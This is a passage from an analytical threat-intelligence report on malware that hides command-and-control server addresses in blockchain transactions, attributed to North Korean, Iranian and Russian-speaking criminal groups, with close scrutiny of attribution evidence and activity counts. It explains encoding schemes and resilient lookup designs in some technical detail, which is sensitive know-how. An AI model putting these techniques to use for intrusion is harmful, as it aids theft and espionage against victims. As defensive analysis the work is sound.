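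| Characters | Calculation | Part of the server's location |
|---|---|---|
| cb | 12 × 16 + 11 = 203 | First number of the IP address |
| 00 | 0 | Second number |
| 71 | 7 × 16 + 1 = 113 | Third number |
| 2a | 2 × 16 + 10 = 42 | Fourth number |
| 01bb | 1 × 256 + 187 = 443 | Port |

The result is 203.0.113.42, port 443. The IP address comes from a range that internet standards reserve for examples, and 443 is the usual port for encrypted web traffic. The other 14 bytes can hold a second server address and filler.

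Nobody has the private key to a made-up recipient address, so any money sent there is lost. Most of the HashHiding transfers carried no money. A few carried 150 wei, a negligible sum, since one ether is a billion billion wei.

OpenSourceMalware considers this an improvement on the earlier Ethereum method because the recipient can change each time. Defenders could watch UNC5342's usual burn address for unexplained data, but they have no reason to watch an ordinary wallet until someone finds the malware that reads it. The comparison applies only to messages in transaction data, since malware that reads a smart contract does not need a burn address.

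A recipient address can hold a server's location but is far too small to hold a program. OpenSourceMalware expected the group to phase out EtherHiding for anything it wanted to protect, but in September the XCTDH malware was still delivering code through Tron, Aptos and BNB Smart Chain, alongside the new Ethereum channel.

The malware in the two npm packages that OpenSourceMalware described used a different wallet and layout from the XCTDH malware. Its recipient address contained one IP address twice, followed by the text "helloipbot!!", and had no port number. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in the six packages that Sonatype described, which used the same wallet, the loader treated the two IP address positions as a main server and a backup.

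The two versions could come from separate teams or from one group that was still experimenting. The server in OpenSourceMalware's packages was in the same block of 256 IP addresses as a server that Ransom-ISAC had found in XCTDH transactions the previous November. Hosting companies rent neighbouring addresses to unrelated customers, so this is only weak evidence of a link between the versions. The evidence connecting HashHiding to the older XCTDH route is stronger, because the same malware contains both.

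### What the attackers take

The XCTDH malware lets the attackers control a machine and quickly steal its data. Antipov describes a recent version of DEV#POPPER, about 2,500 lines of code long, that records keystrokes, monitors the clipboard and runs the attackers' commands. A companion program, OmniStealer, collects data from browsers, password managers and cloud services, and searches for 153 targets related to cryptocurrency wallets.

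The wallets provide immediate money, but passwords and cloud accounts can be worth more in the long run if they give access to an employer's systems. Kojusner and colleagues think the group wants intelligence as well as cryptocurrency. Malwarebytes' *Omnistealer uses the blockchain to steal everything it can* (2026) warns that ordinary users are at risk, not just companies.

There is little public information about the number of victims. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, reports that the two NullReceiver packages went onto npm on 28 July 2026 and reached nearly 700 downloads before their removal. Probably far fewer people were infected, since security scanners and automated systems also download npm packages. Çıtak reports a warning from researchers that OmniStealer could rival WannaCry, the 2017 attack that hit hundreds of thousands of computers. The comparison seems far-fetched because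 WannaCry spread between computers without anyone's help, while OmniStealer has mostly depended on developers running a stranger's code.

Basis Desk's *DPRK Fake Interview Scheme Behind Binance Hack* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Chainalysis report from November, estimates that thefts beginning with fake interviews caused losses of more than $14.3 million over 18 months. There were dozens of attacks, and the victims included individuals and cryptocurrency projects. The estimate covers these thefts whether or not the malware used a blockchain, so it is not a total for dead drops.

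The theft of $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 was more than 400 times as large. *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers used fake recruitment interviews and that Binance had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts during the year. North Korea denied responsibility, but the FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, its name for a North Korean group distinct from UNC5342.

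The Tron and Aptos details in Basis Desk's article come from campaigns other than the Binance theft. The article discusses the theft and blockchain dead drops together, which could give the impression that the theft relied on them. Binance's list of the attackers' methods, as Greig quotes it, includes malicious downloads and a compromised internal AI tool but no dead drop.

### Twenty-nine signals a day from one wallet

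According to Antipov, one Ethereum wallet sent 2,655 HashHiding signals between 23 June and 21 September 2026, or roughly 29 a day. That is more than two and a half times the average of 11.1 writes a day that Chainalysis reported for all the campaigns it counted.

Almost all of the signals repeated a server location the malware already had. Antipov reports that the attackers changed the encoded location four times in 90 days, which works out to more than 660 signals per change.

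The attackers probably repeat the transfers because of how the malware searches for them. The HashHiding module looks through recent Ethereum blocks, the batches in which the network records transactions, for a transfer from the right sender. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so a single transfer would soon be too far back to find. Sending the same message repeatedly keeps a copy in the recent blocks. The malware in OpenSourceMalware's packages instead looks up the wallet's latest outgoing transfer, however old it is, so the attackers need only one transfer each time they change servers. Two groups with the same number of victims and servers could therefore produce very different numbers of transfers.

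Chainalysis may not have counted these signals. Its data could have ended around the time they began, and Ethereum may not be among the five blockchains it tracks. A count based on suspicious contracts or transaction data would also miss them. But the Tom's Hardware story mentions "phantom wallets", which suggests that Chainalysis knew about made-up recipients.

If the figure of 11.1 writes a day in the summer of 2026 excludes the signals, adding them would raise it to about 40. The rise from 2.06 a day at the start would then be nearly twentyfold instead of fivefold, because of one wallet with a repetitive schedule.

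If Chainalysis did count this wallet's signals, its average of 11.1 writes a day could not cover only the last three months, because the wallet alone sent 29 a day. The average could cover the full year up to publication. At a steady rate, the wallet would have sent about 2,500 signals by 16 September, out of roughly 4,050 writes in the year. Everyone else would then have made about 4.2 writes a day, and the rise without this wallet would be about twofold.

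Counting only changes to the instructions would avoid most of this problem. The HashHiding wallet would then count for four writes in the 90 days after its first message, about one every three weeks. Analysts would still have to decide how to treat entries of unknown purpose. While examining transactions around the XCTDH wallets, Ransom-ISAC found a chest X-ray, a sample medical report and the message "Hello my name is Charlie". It thought they might be tests, but could not be sure.

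Good defensive work could still inflate such a count, and the XCTDH records may contain an example. Ransom-ISAC extracted the server addresses from XCTDH transactions and recorded when each first appeared. Four appeared in the four months before Ransom-ISAC's first report on 20 October 2025, and three more in the five weeks after. Some of the older servers also appeared less often after the first two reports. The attackers may have been replacing servers that the reports exposed.

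## Iranian campaigns: evidence from exposed servers and malware

The published evidence against UNC5342 is mainly malware and wallet records, but for Iran, researchers have also seen files on an attacker's server. In early March 2026, they found a server used by MuddyWater, an Iranian espionage group, with its files open to anyone. One file was a script that installs malware that finds its command-and-control server through an Ethereum smart contract.

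### The link between MuddyWater and the ministry

MuddyWater, which security companies also call Seedworm, Mango Sandstorm, TA450 and Static Kitten, has been active since at least 2017. US Cyber Command attributed the group to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security, as Cisco Talos noted in a study of the group's attacks on Turkey. A February 2022 advisory from CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency), the FBI, Cyber Command and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described MuddyWater as government-sponsored. CISA considers the group a subordinate element within the ministry, according to Check Point Research's *Iranian MOIS Actors & the Cyber Crime Connection* (2026).

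Most of the group's work is espionage, often against telecommunications, defence and energy organisations. Talos also describes thefts of intellectual property and attempts to deploy ransomware.

Researchers link a particular server to MuddyWater by comparing its tools, targets and addresses with those from the group's earlier operations. Outsiders can check much of that comparison, but they mostly have to trust the governments about the group's link to the ministry.

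### What the open server held

Ctrl-Alt-Intel's *MuddyWater Exposed* (4 March 2026) attributed the server to MuddyWater with high confidence. The operators had left directory listing on, so visitors could browse the server's folders and download the files.

The files covered most stages of an intrusion. SOC Prime's (2026) summary of the study lists KeyC2, PersianC2 and ArenaC2, three command-and-control programs that the group had built itself. The operators had scanned the internet for devices with known flaws and tried common passwords against large numbers of accounts. One of their tools guessed passwords for Outlook webmail, and its code contained comments in Farsi.

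The targets were organisations in Israel, Jordan, Egypt, the United Arab Emirates, Portugal and the United States. Securitricks (2026), in an abstract of the same study, lists their sectors as government, defence, finance, health, transport and technology. Israel seems to have been the main interest, since the server held lists of Israeli IP address ranges. These lists show where the operators meant to look, so their length doesn't indicate how many organisations were breached.

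The study also reported that MuddyWater used an Ethereum contract to publish the addresses of its servers. The security company eSentire examined the same open directory and reported in *MuddyWater APT + Tsundere Botnet* (2026) that one wallet had sent the contract three transactions, which together listed two servers. Red Piranha (2026), another security company, dates the contract to 6 August 2025 but gives two dates for its last update, 8 December 2025 and 22 February 2026.

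On either date, this channel was used very little. The campaigns that Chainalysis counted made 11.1 malicious writes a day, enough to match the contract's three updates in about six and a half hours. MuddyWater may have been a serious threat to its targets, but this contract contributed almost nothing to the surge. If Iran accounts for a large part of the state-linked writes, most must have come from somewhere else.

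### How ChainShell finds its server

The London security consultancy JUMPSEC published a longer study in April 2026, based on the server and 15 malware samples. JUMPSEC gave the name ChainShell to the program that reads the Ethereum contract.

A script on the server, reset.ps1, starts the infection. It runs in PowerShell, a scripting tool built into Windows. The script installs Node, decrypts two JavaScript programs stored inside itself, and runs them. One is ChainShell, and the other makes ChainShell start again whenever the user logs in.

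ChainShell first checks the language of the Windows installation and quits if it belongs to Russia or certain other former Soviet countries. This check is one of several signs that MuddyWater got the program from a Russian-speaking supplier. ChainShell then queries ten RPC providers for the value stored in the contract.

According to eSentire, the malware queries all the providers at once and picks the address that comes back most often. This protects it against outages and against a false address from a single provider. A defender might persuade an RPC provider to return such an address to sinkhole the infected machines, which would work if the malware trusted only that provider. But if six of ChainShell's ten providers refused to answer and one returned a false address, the other three would still return the real one, and ChainShell would connect to it.

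Once connected, ChainShell obtains an encryption key and sends the server a description of the machine, including its graphics card, Windows version and disk serial number. It then runs whatever JavaScript the server sends and returns the results. JUMPSEC found no built-in password stealer or keylogger. The operators send each tool when they want it, so a captured copy of the program doesn't show what they did to a victim.

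eSentire analysed this program on 12 March and called it Tsundere, after a botnet that researchers had uncovered in late 2025. JUMPSEC later wrote that no other company had documented the program. Both companies list the same cryptographic fingerprint for reset.ps1, the script that produced the program, so the programs they describe must be the same.

ChainShell got a new name because JUMPSEC found no code in common between it and a version of Tsundere that runs on Deno, an alternative to Node. But Check Point describes a botnet that relied largely on Node and sometimes switched to Deno, so ChainShell could be the Node version. Red Piranha found that one of the two servers named in the contract was running a login page for the Tsundere control panel, which makes this likely. The two names in these reports therefore probably refer to one Iranian blockchain program.

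The login page also had open registration. If strangers could sign up, the server may have belonged to the supplier, with MuddyWater as one of several customers. The supplier could then also have owned the wallet that updated the contract. The published evidence does not establish whether those updates should be classified as Iranian or criminal activity.

### High and moderate confidence in the JUMPSEC study

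Much of the study concerns CastleRAT, a remote-access program from the same supplier. It can open a hidden desktop where the attacker uses the victim's browser while the victim keeps working. JUMPSEC had two versions, Build 13 and Build 120, both hidden in image files, and linked them to a third, Build 666, that another company had analysed.

JUMPSEC rated its main claims separately:

| Claim | Confidence | Main evidence |
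|---|---|---|
| MuddyWater ran the open server | High | Farsi comments, Israeli targets, Ctrl-Alt-Intel's analysis |
| The server deployed ChainShell | High | Its copy of reset.ps1 matched one that JUMPSEC had collected elsewhere |
| The server controlled Build 13 | High | The operator had tested the network port that Build 13 uses |
| A customer account in the malware was MuddyWater's | High | Signing certificates and a shared campaign name |
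| MuddyWater ran the server for Builds 120 and 666 | Medium-high | The same campaign name, but no trace of that server's address in the exposed files |

In its summary, JUMPSEC expresses high confidence that MuddyWater operated at least two CastleRAT builds against Israeli targets, but the table fully supports this only for Build 13. JUMPSEC has moderate confidence that the group deployed further JavaScript malware from the same infrastructure, and it warns that finding such malware on a victim's machine does not prove MuddyWater was there. A ransomware operation called LeakNet used identical code with different account details.

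The match between the two copies of reset.ps1 puts the supplier's malware on MuddyWater's server. In a press release, JUMPSEC (2026) calls the link between MuddyWater's infrastructure and the supplier "conclusive", which is fair for this match but too strong for the study as a whole. The match alone can't establish that MuddyWater ever ran ChainShell on a target's computer.

### What the signing certificates prove

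JUMPSEC's other main evidence is code-signing certificates, which identify a program's publisher to Windows and make the program look more trustworthy. Certificates in the names "Amy Cherne" and "Donald Gay" were used to sign StageComp, a known MuddyWater tool, as well as malware from the criminal supplier.

Check Point had suggested in March that this overlap might only mean that MuddyWater and the users of CastleLoader, the program that installs CastleRAT, had bought certificates from the same source. JUMPSEC replied that it could now confirm MuddyWater as a customer, because malware signed in the name of Amy Cherne contained an account number and campaign name that also appeared in other samples, including the CastleRAT builds.

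Check Point's list of samples somewhat supports its caution. The 13 malware samples were signed with ten certificates, and no certificate signed more than one malware family. Both StageComp samples carry a certificate in the name of Donald Gay, while the Deno sample at the start of JUMPSEC's chain carries one in the name of Amy Cherne. JUMPSEC says the Amy Cherne certificate also signed StageComp, but the StageComp sample in its appendix is one of the two that Check Point lists under Donald Gay. JUMPSEC may have had other samples, but in the published ones the connection is two invented or borrowed identities, which one certificate seller could have supplied to several buyers.

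The repeated account number is good evidence that one customer ran several pieces of the supplier's malware. The certificates are weaker evidence that this customer was MuddyWater. The exposed server is stronger evidence of that link, because it held both the group's own tools and the supplier's malware.

In *The Water Is So Muddy That You Can’t See Clearly The Big Picture* (2026), the researcher k3yp0d describes what the security company SentinelOne saw on its customers' machines. In some cases a Tsundere infection came first, followed by intruders using known MuddyWater servers and tools. In others the intruders got in with MuddyWater's usual malicious Office documents and then installed Tsundere by hand. A shared certificate seller would not explain that pattern. SentinelOne's data are private, however, so other researchers can't check the individual cases. Check Point had earlier judged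 that MuddyWater probably used Tsundere, based on a server and one vendor's customer data.

k3yp0d does not equate the criminal activity with MuddyWater, and suspects that a Russian-speaking criminal may be working with the group directly. Rented malware makes such cases easy to misread, in both directions. Investigators may dismiss an Iranian intrusion as ordinary crime, as JUMPSEC fears, or blame Iran for something another customer did.

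Some attributions to North Korea are also disputed. Malpedia links the program EtherRAT to UNC5342, but k3yp0d argues that a security company was wrong to attribute it to North Korea and that a supposed Windows version was really Tsundere. The same post places the April ransomware intrusion investigated by The DFIR Report in a campaign that had earlier spread Tsundere. If k3yp0d is right, some activity attributed to North Korea was the work of criminals or Iran. Attributing one country's writes to the other would not change Chainalysis's combined figure for the two, but counting criminals' writes as a state's would inflate it.

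### Bitcoin payments to Satoshi's address

Chainalysis described a different Iranian method in September 2026. Attackers it suspects of working for the ministry sent small Bitcoin payments to a well-known address associated with Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator. The payments carried encoded routing data, which the malware used to find its server.

The attackers do not control the address. They don't need to, because anybody can send coins to it and the blockchain keeps a public list of the payments it receives. The malware looks up that list, picks out the attackers' payments and decodes them. The attackers lose the coins they send, which costs them little if the payments are small.

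A sender can put a message in a Bitcoin payment in several ways, including attaching a short piece of data or using the amount itself. For instance, the IP address 203.0.113.42 (reserved for use in examples) could be encoded as two numbers, 203 × 256 + 0 = 51,968 and 113 × 256 + 42 = 28,970. Two payments of those amounts in satoshis (the smallest unit of bitcoin) would give the malware the whole address, while anyone without the malware would see only two small, odd amounts.

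A famous address has advantages over a new one. People have sent small tributes to Satoshi's addresses for years, so a few more would attract little notice. A program that looks up the address could belong to a student or a collector. The police also cannot shut down the channel by seizing the recipient's wallet, because the recipient is not involved.

Using somebody else's address also creates a problem for the attackers, because strangers can send payments to it and the malware has to distinguish those from its operators' messages. It could accept payments only from a particular wallet, or only those that decode to something valid with a secret key. If it accepted any payment in the right format, a defender who had worked out the format could send a payment directing the infected machines to a server the defender chose.

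Satoshi's address also makes attribution harder. Thousands of unrelated people have paid into it, so a payment there doesn't link the sender to anyone, as a payment to a shared private wallet would. Chainalysis therefore relied on the malware family, how the malware decoded the payments, the timing, and the servers the decoded data led to. The malware shows which payments are messages, and its decoding method turns them into server addresses. If those servers came into use soon after the payments, coincidence is unlikely. If investigators already knew the servers or the malware from a group's earlier operations, they have a reason to name that group.

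Such a case depends on the earlier attribution of the malware and servers. One malware family can have several users, as with ChainShell, so Chainalysis's word "suspected" seems about right.

### Infy, another Iranian group with an interest in blockchains

The malware may be Tornado, a backdoor belonging to Infy, an Iranian state-sponsored group also known as Prince of Persia. OffSeq's *Infy Hackers Resume Operations with New C2 Servers* describes a system that generates server names partly from blockchain data, as well as a separate channel through Telegram. The group's recent targets appear to include organisations in Germany and India.

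The resemblance to the Bitcoin case suggests a link but could be superficial. Malware that generates domain names needs a changing input that defenders can't predict, such as the newest entries on a blockchain. Attackers using this design would post nothing themselves, but would wait for strangers' transactions to determine the next name and then register it. Chainalysis would then have no malicious writes to count, whereas the payments to Satoshi's address were deliberate messages. OffSeq's short description fits either design, so it isn't enough to link Tornado to the payments.

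The evidence that Infy is Iranian differs from the evidence against MuddyWater. Infy resumed work in late January 2026, after a nationwide internet blackout in Iran ended. The group therefore probably has people in the country, although the timing doesn't show who employs them. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company SafeBreach extracted every message from a private Telegram group that Infy used, recovering 118 files and 14 links with encoded commands for its malware.

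### One operation or several

The Ethereum and Bitcoin cases look like separate operations. ChainShell reads a value from a contract that somebody can update, while the malware in the Bitcoin case searches payments to an address that the attackers can't control. JUMPSEC and eSentire both analyzed the ChainShell installer, and neither describes a Bitcoin lookup.

The attackers may also have obtained the two methods in different ways. In its summary, Chainalysis lists Iranian state operators among those "developing distinct blockchain dead drop techniques". That description fits MuddyWater's Ethereum contract poorly if JUMPSEC is right that the group bought the capability ready-made. It fits the Bitcoin payments better, provided the attackers devised that method themselves.

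Separate operations could still serve one ministry, since two teams with the same employer could easily choose different methods. Check Point associates the ministry with at least two groups, MuddyWater and Void Manticore, which attacks Israeli targets under the name Handala. A shared server, a common source of fees or the same operator account would be good evidence of closer cooperation. An interest in blockchains is too common to show this, now that criminals and North Koreans use them too.

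MuddyWater did not depend on blockchains either. Unit 42 found the group controlling other malware through Telegram and custom network traffic, and the open server held three control programs the group had written itself. Blocking every blockchain lookup would have interfered with only one of its tools.

Not all Iranian state hackers work for the ministry. Check Point Research's *Fast and Furious* (2026) tracks Nimbus Manticore, a group affiliated with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force with its own intelligence arm. The group used fake websites for aviation and software companies to target people in Europe, the United States and the Middle East. We can infer little about what the Guards' hackers were using from evidence about MuddyWater's contract.

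### The war and the August sanctions

The United States and Israel began their military campaign against Iran, which the United States called Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. Iran's blockchain activity predates the war. By Red Piranha's date, the Ethereum contract was almost seven months old when the war started. It also already held its final server address, whichever of Red Piranha's two dates for the last update is correct.

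Builds 13 and 120 of CastleRAT, compiled 48 hours apart, also predate the attack. JUMPSEC considers the timing consistent with preparation for an expected escalation. That is plausible, since a government that fears a war has good reason to get into its enemies' networks beforehand. The same dates would also fit routine work, because a group as active as MuddyWater would have had new malware ready before almost any date. Unit 42 counted four waves of MuddyWater attacks on a single marine and energy company in the Middle East between August 2025 and February 2026.

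Activity continued after the war began and after researchers exposed the server. JUMPSEC found installers compiled on 11 March, JavaScript samples from 16 March, and a malicious document that contacted MuddyWater's infrastructure as late as 20 March. The document is the best evidence that MuddyWater itself was still active, because the supplier could have built the installers and scripts for any of its customers.

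In the best-known Iranian cyberattack of the war, Handala wiped more than 200,000 systems at Stryker, a US medical technology company, on 11 March. The attack involved no blockchain. According to Red Piranha, the attackers hijacked the company's device-management service and deployed no malware. The durable channel that a blockchain provides to infected machines is more useful for espionage, where an intruder wants to stay for months, than for an attack that is over in a day.

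MuddyWater may also have used ransomware as a disguise. Rapid7 investigated an intrusion from early 2026 in which the attackers presented themselves as part of the Chaos ransomware operation. It linked them to MuddyWater with moderate confidence, based on evidence that included a signing certificate and the attackers' servers. k3yp0d identifies the certificate as a Donald Gay certificate, so the doubts about shared certificates also apply to that part of the evidence.

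Iran was already using dead drops before the war, but the war could have increased their use. Testing this would require monthly counts of Iranian writes before and after 28 February, which the published averages don't provide.

The US sanctions of August 2026 can't have prompted MuddyWater's contract, because they came about five months after researchers had described it and a month before Chainalysis published its report. Sanctions also do little to block this technique directly. If the US Treasury lists a wallet, American companies must refuse to deal with it, but its owner can still sign transactions and computers elsewhere can still accept them. The fees are also too small for financial pressure to matter much. Bloomberg Government's *Iran’s $7.8 Billion Crypto Market Draws Fresh Attention in War* (2026) reports that Iranian citizens and authorities increasingly use cryptocurrency to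 store and move money, so a state group should have little trouble finding the few dollars that an update costs. Sanctions might have more effect on the RPC providers. If a US provider stopped answering lookups for a listed contract, ChainShell would lose one vote and still have nine.

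## What "Russia-linked" covers: criminal groups and rented malware

ChainShell contains Russian text and does not run on Russian computers, which can make an Iranian operation look Russian even if the Russian government is not involved.

The phrase "Russia-linked groups" in Uko's headline could mean groups directed by the Russian state, groups based in Russia, or criminals who speak Russian. Each claim needs different evidence. Russian comments in a program suggest that its author speaks Russian, a language also spoken by millions of people in Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Israel. Showing where the author lives requires something like a network address or an arrest, and showing state direction requires evidence of who gives the orders.

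For most of the groups that researchers have described, the evidence only goes as far as language:

| Group | Best-supported description |
|---|---|
| TAG-150, supplier of the malware CastleLoader and CastleRAT | Russian-speaking, with one operator possibly in Russia |
| Developer of the Tsundere botnet | Russian-speaking |
| Operators of GlassWorm, a botnet aimed at software developers | Russian-speaking, probably in Russia |
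| Criminals who rent out malware controlled through Polygon | Russian-speaking |
| Author of the Smargaft botnet | Russian-speaking, probably Russian |
| UNC5142, which spread malware through hacked websites | Nationality unknown |

None of the companies that studied these groups attributes a blockchain dead drop to a Russian state service. North Korea was the first state that Kojusner and colleagues had seen using EtherHiding, and Chainalysis's later summary names no Russian state operator. Russian agencies could be using the technique undetected, or renting criminals' malware as MuddyWater did.

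### TAG-150 and its customers

TAG-150 is the security company Recorded Future's name for a group active since at least March 2025. The name comes from the company's September 2025 study, *From CastleLoader to CastleRAT*. CastleLoader installs other malware on a computer, including password stealers and CastleRAT. Many victims start the infection themselves through a trick called ClickFix, in which a web page shows a fake error or security check and tells them to copy and run a command. Recorded Future cites an infection rate of 28.7% among people who interacted with the malicious links.

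The group arranges its servers in layers. Infected machines connect to the outer layer, which the operators usually control through intermediate servers. A further layer probably holds backups. Investigators who seize an outer server may learn little about the people running it.

Recorded Future found no advertisements for the malware on criminal forums, so the claim that TAG-150 rents it out is an inference. *GrayBravo’s CastleLoader Activity Clusters Target Multiple Industries*, the company's follow-up with data to 10 November 2025, strengthened the evidence by describing four sets of attackers who all used CastleLoader but had no technical links to one another. The report also renamed TAG-150 as GrayBravo.

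One set sends American trucking companies fake freight quotes. It has re-registered the expired domain names of real logistics firms and seems to have accounts on the websites where truckers look for loads. Two others separately impersonate Booking.com. The fourth uses malicious advertisements and fake installers for IT tools such as Zabbix. Most of the suspected CastleRAT victims were in the United States, and some were probably private individuals. These targets have little in common with MuddyWater's, which is consistent with customers choosing their own victims.

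The best evidence that someone in the group is in Russia is a Russian home internet address that Recorded Future saw connecting to the service's servers. The same address regularly contacted the network behind Tox, an encrypted messaging program. Its user may well be an operator, perhaps a second one working separately from the first. But attackers also route traffic through other people's home connections, so the address alone isn't enough to establish where the operator lives.

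Recorded Future also found a possible link to a forum user called Sparja. A control panel titled "Sparja" used a style file with the same name as one in CastleLoader's panels. Recorded Future believes Sparja is active on XSS, a Russian-language criminal forum. However, in December 2024 Sparja was looking to buy or rent a program for installing malware, so Sparja could as easily have been a future customer of TAG-150 as its founder.

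Some of the Russian text associated with the service clearly comes from its users. One of the groups impersonating Booking.com ran bulk email tools with Russian titles. The titles indicate the language of whoever built or bought those tools, but they aren't evidence about CastleLoader's developer.

JUMPSEC's attribution of ChainShell to TAG-150 is the basis for calling the group a supplier of blockchain dead drops. Recorded Future found that the group's CastleRAT malware looked up its server on profile pages at Steam, a video game platform, rather than on a blockchain.

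### Tsundere's contract and marketplace

Tsundere's use of a blockchain is much better documented. According to Kaspersky's *Blockchain and Node.js abused by Tsundere*, the malware's developer first appeared in October 2024 with 287 malicious npm packages, many named to resemble popular ones. The packages infected Windows, macOS and Linux, but npm removed them and the developer gave up that approach. Around July 2025, the developer returned with a botnet for Windows. Kaspersky found installers named after the shooting games Valorant and Counter-Strike 2, which suggests people looking for pirated games were among the targets.

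Kaspersky lists five server addresses that the botnet's administrators stored in its Ethereum contract between 4 May and 19 August 2025. The time between updates shrank from 48 days to 23, then 20, then 16. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the contract had received 26 transactions since its creation on 23 September 2024. That averages about one every 16 days over roughly 14 months.

Anyone who found the botnet's control panel could register an account. Users with a licence could generate their own copies of the malware, each with an identifier linking it to them. They could offer their infected machines to other criminals in a built-in market, route traffic through them, and deposit and withdraw Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who is paying whom. Only 90 to 115 infected machines were usually connected at a time.

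Kaspersky concluded with high confidence from text in the malware that its developer was probably a Russian speaker. It also found that the server hosting Tsundere's panel hosted the panel for 123 Stealer, a password stealer rented out for $120 a month. A forum user called koneko had advertised 123 Stealer and described themselves as a "node malware senior". The shared server and the advertisement make koneko a good candidate for Tsundere's developer, but neither shows where koneko lives. Kaspersky is based in Moscow and has reason to be careful about accusing the Russian state, so its silence is weak evidence that the state was not involved. Its case for a criminal developer, however, relies on a server and forum posts that other researchers could examine.

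The study also supports eSentire's view that ChainShell is Tsundere. Kaspersky's description of Tsundere closely matches ChainShell, including the Node release the script installs and the name of the function that returns results to the server. The main difference is that the version Kaspersky describes goes through its RPC providers one after another, while ChainShell compares their answers. ChainShell is therefore almost certainly a later version of Tsundere.

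That makes it less clear who supplied MuddyWater. JUMPSEC assigned ChainShell to TAG-150 partly because it contains Russian text and is built not to run in former Soviet countries, but both traits fit koneko equally well. JUMPSEC also considered ChainShell part of the same platform as CastleRAT, which the same operator deployed. TAG-150 could have resold koneko's program, TAG-150 and koneko could be working together, or MuddyWater could have bought from both.

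### What language evidence can establish

The clearest published claim that a campaign is based in Russia is about GlassWorm. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* describes a botnet with four ways to reach its operators: the Solana blockchain, a network between infected machines, the titles of Google Calendar events, and ordinary servers. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that CrowdStrike had cut off all four at once in a coordinated operation, because the operators could have used any surviving channel to rebuild the others. According to IT Brief UK, infected machines now contact a harmless address that CrowdStrike runs.

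CrowdStrike thinks the operators are probably criminals in Russia. It cites Russian comments in the code and a check that makes the malware quit if the computer's language, location settings or time zone suggest it is in the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet countries. Criminals in the region often avoid local victims to give local police less reason to pursue them, so the check is some evidence of where the operators are as well as what language they speak.

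CrowdStrike did not treat the attribution as definitive. According to IT Brief UK, it warned that other developers can copy such a check and that a comment in Russian need not come from a native speaker. The pattern had lasted more than a year, which makes a one-off imitation less likely. Even so, this evidence supports "Russian-speaking" better than "in Russia", and it doesn't point to the Russian government.

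The CIS check can be misleading when the developer and the attacker are different people, as with MuddyWater's malware. Iranian operators have no obvious need to avoid Russian computers, but a program they rent will skip them anyway. eSentire found that this copy of Tsundere also skips Ukrainian computers. A program built for Russian intelligence during Russia's war with Ukraine would be very unlikely to do that, so the check fits a criminal custom much better than a state project.

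Similar code and shared hosting can also mislead investigators. eSentire noticed that the scripts on MuddyWater's server resembled the North Korean malware DEV#POPPER, probably because both developers had disguised their code with the same free tool. Recorded Future traced some of the Booking.com campaign to two Russian-registered networks with reported links to BEARHOST, a hosting operation that ignores complaints about crime. BEARHOST and associated companies reportedly also served North Korea's Lazarus Group and the Iranian cryptocurrency exchange Nobitex, so a server on such a network could belong to a Russian, North Korean or Iranian customer.

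UNC5142's contracts contain functions named after the tea ceremony, Shibuya Crossing, the Asakusa temple and other things associated with Japan, but Magee and colleagues don't conclude that the group is Japanese. They assign it no nationality and describe it only as financially motivated. Many criminals who use EtherHiding seem to speak Russian, but that is a poor reason to count UNC5142 as Russian.

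How UNC5142 made money is also unclear. The group delivered at least four password stealers, including Vidar and Lumma for Windows and Atomic for Macs. Google did not attribute the stealers to UNC5142, because the group might have been distributing them for other criminals. It might instead have been collecting passwords to sell. If it was a distributor, a single blockchain entry could have served UNC5142, the stealer's developer and the customer who received the passwords, possibly in three different countries.

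UNC5142 hacked thousands of web pages but would add little to a count of blockchain writes. From December 2024 to May 2025, Google saw it update its main contracts about once a month, and sometimes every two weeks. Even one update session every two weeks would come to about 13 in six months, though each session could involve several transactions. The last update Google recorded was on 23 July 2025, about when Chainalysis's comparison begins, so the group's apparent departure would have changed the count little.

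### Whose blockchain entry is it?

An entry involving rented malware can be counted under the supplier or the customer. JUMPSEC argues that MuddyWater was the customer, largely because of where it found Russian and Farsi text. The Russian appears in error messages and other working parts of the malware's code, whereas someone faking a Russian origin would more likely have planted it in the file's metadata. The Farsi comments were in a tool on the server, which fits an Iranian operator using somebody else's malware.

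CastleRAT also comes from a template. Its builder inserts a campaign name and build number for each customer and leaves the rest of the code largely unchanged. LeakNet's use of the related Deno malware is probably the best evidence of a shared service, because a ransomware gang would be unlikely to have a tool that MuddyWater had written for its own spying.

Some earlier descriptions did not distinguish between using malware and writing it. According to JUMPSEC, Symantec attributed the Deno malware to MuddyWater in March 2026 and named it DinDoor. JUMPSEC accepts Symantec's evidence that MuddyWater used the program, but objects that the name implies the group developed it. Microsoft's antivirus label for one installer in JUMPSEC's list contains "MuddyWater", while Symantec's label for the same file, Fakeset, refers to a downloader for CastleLoader. If another customer used that installer,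 Microsoft's alert could lead the victim to blame Iran.

MITRE's *Tsundere Botnet* (2026), an entry in a widely used public catalogue of attackers' tools, describes DinDoor as a MuddyWater-linked variant of Tsundere and the botnet's owner as a probable Russian speaker. This sensibly separates MuddyWater's role from the owner's. However, JUMPSEC found no shared code between DinDoor, which runs on Deno, and ChainShell, so the two may not belong in one family.

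Renting malware doesn't require an agreement between Moscow and Tehran. JUMPSEC found no evidence of one in this case, though it thinks the countries' defence ties make cooperation more plausible. MuddyWater may have needed only a seller who accepted cryptocurrency, and the seller may not have known who was buying.

MuddyWater was a customer, but that does not establish who updated the Ethereum contract. In the service that Kaspersky studied, the administrators stored new server addresses, and the panel used the malware's identifiers to match each machine to a customer. One update could therefore redirect every customer's machines, and customers did not need an Ethereum wallet.

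The malware on MuddyWater's server used a newer contract. MuddyWater could have controlled that contract as part of a private copy of the system, especially if the group had bought the source code. Or the supplier could have maintained a separate contract for one customer, as Chae reports the criminals on Polygon do. Kaspersky published seven wallets that had changed the address in Tsundere's main contract. If the wallet behind the newer contract is one of those seven, or received its money from one of them, the supplier is the more likely owner. Neither JUMPSEC nor eSentire reports making that comparison.

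The choice matters a great deal for a count by country. The two contracts had 29 known transactions between them: 26 for the main Tsundere contract by November 2025 and three for the one linked to MuddyWater. Treating each as a malicious write gives three very different results:

| How an analyst assigns the entries | Iran | Russian-speaking criminals |
|---|---|---|
| By the malware's developer | 0 | 29 |
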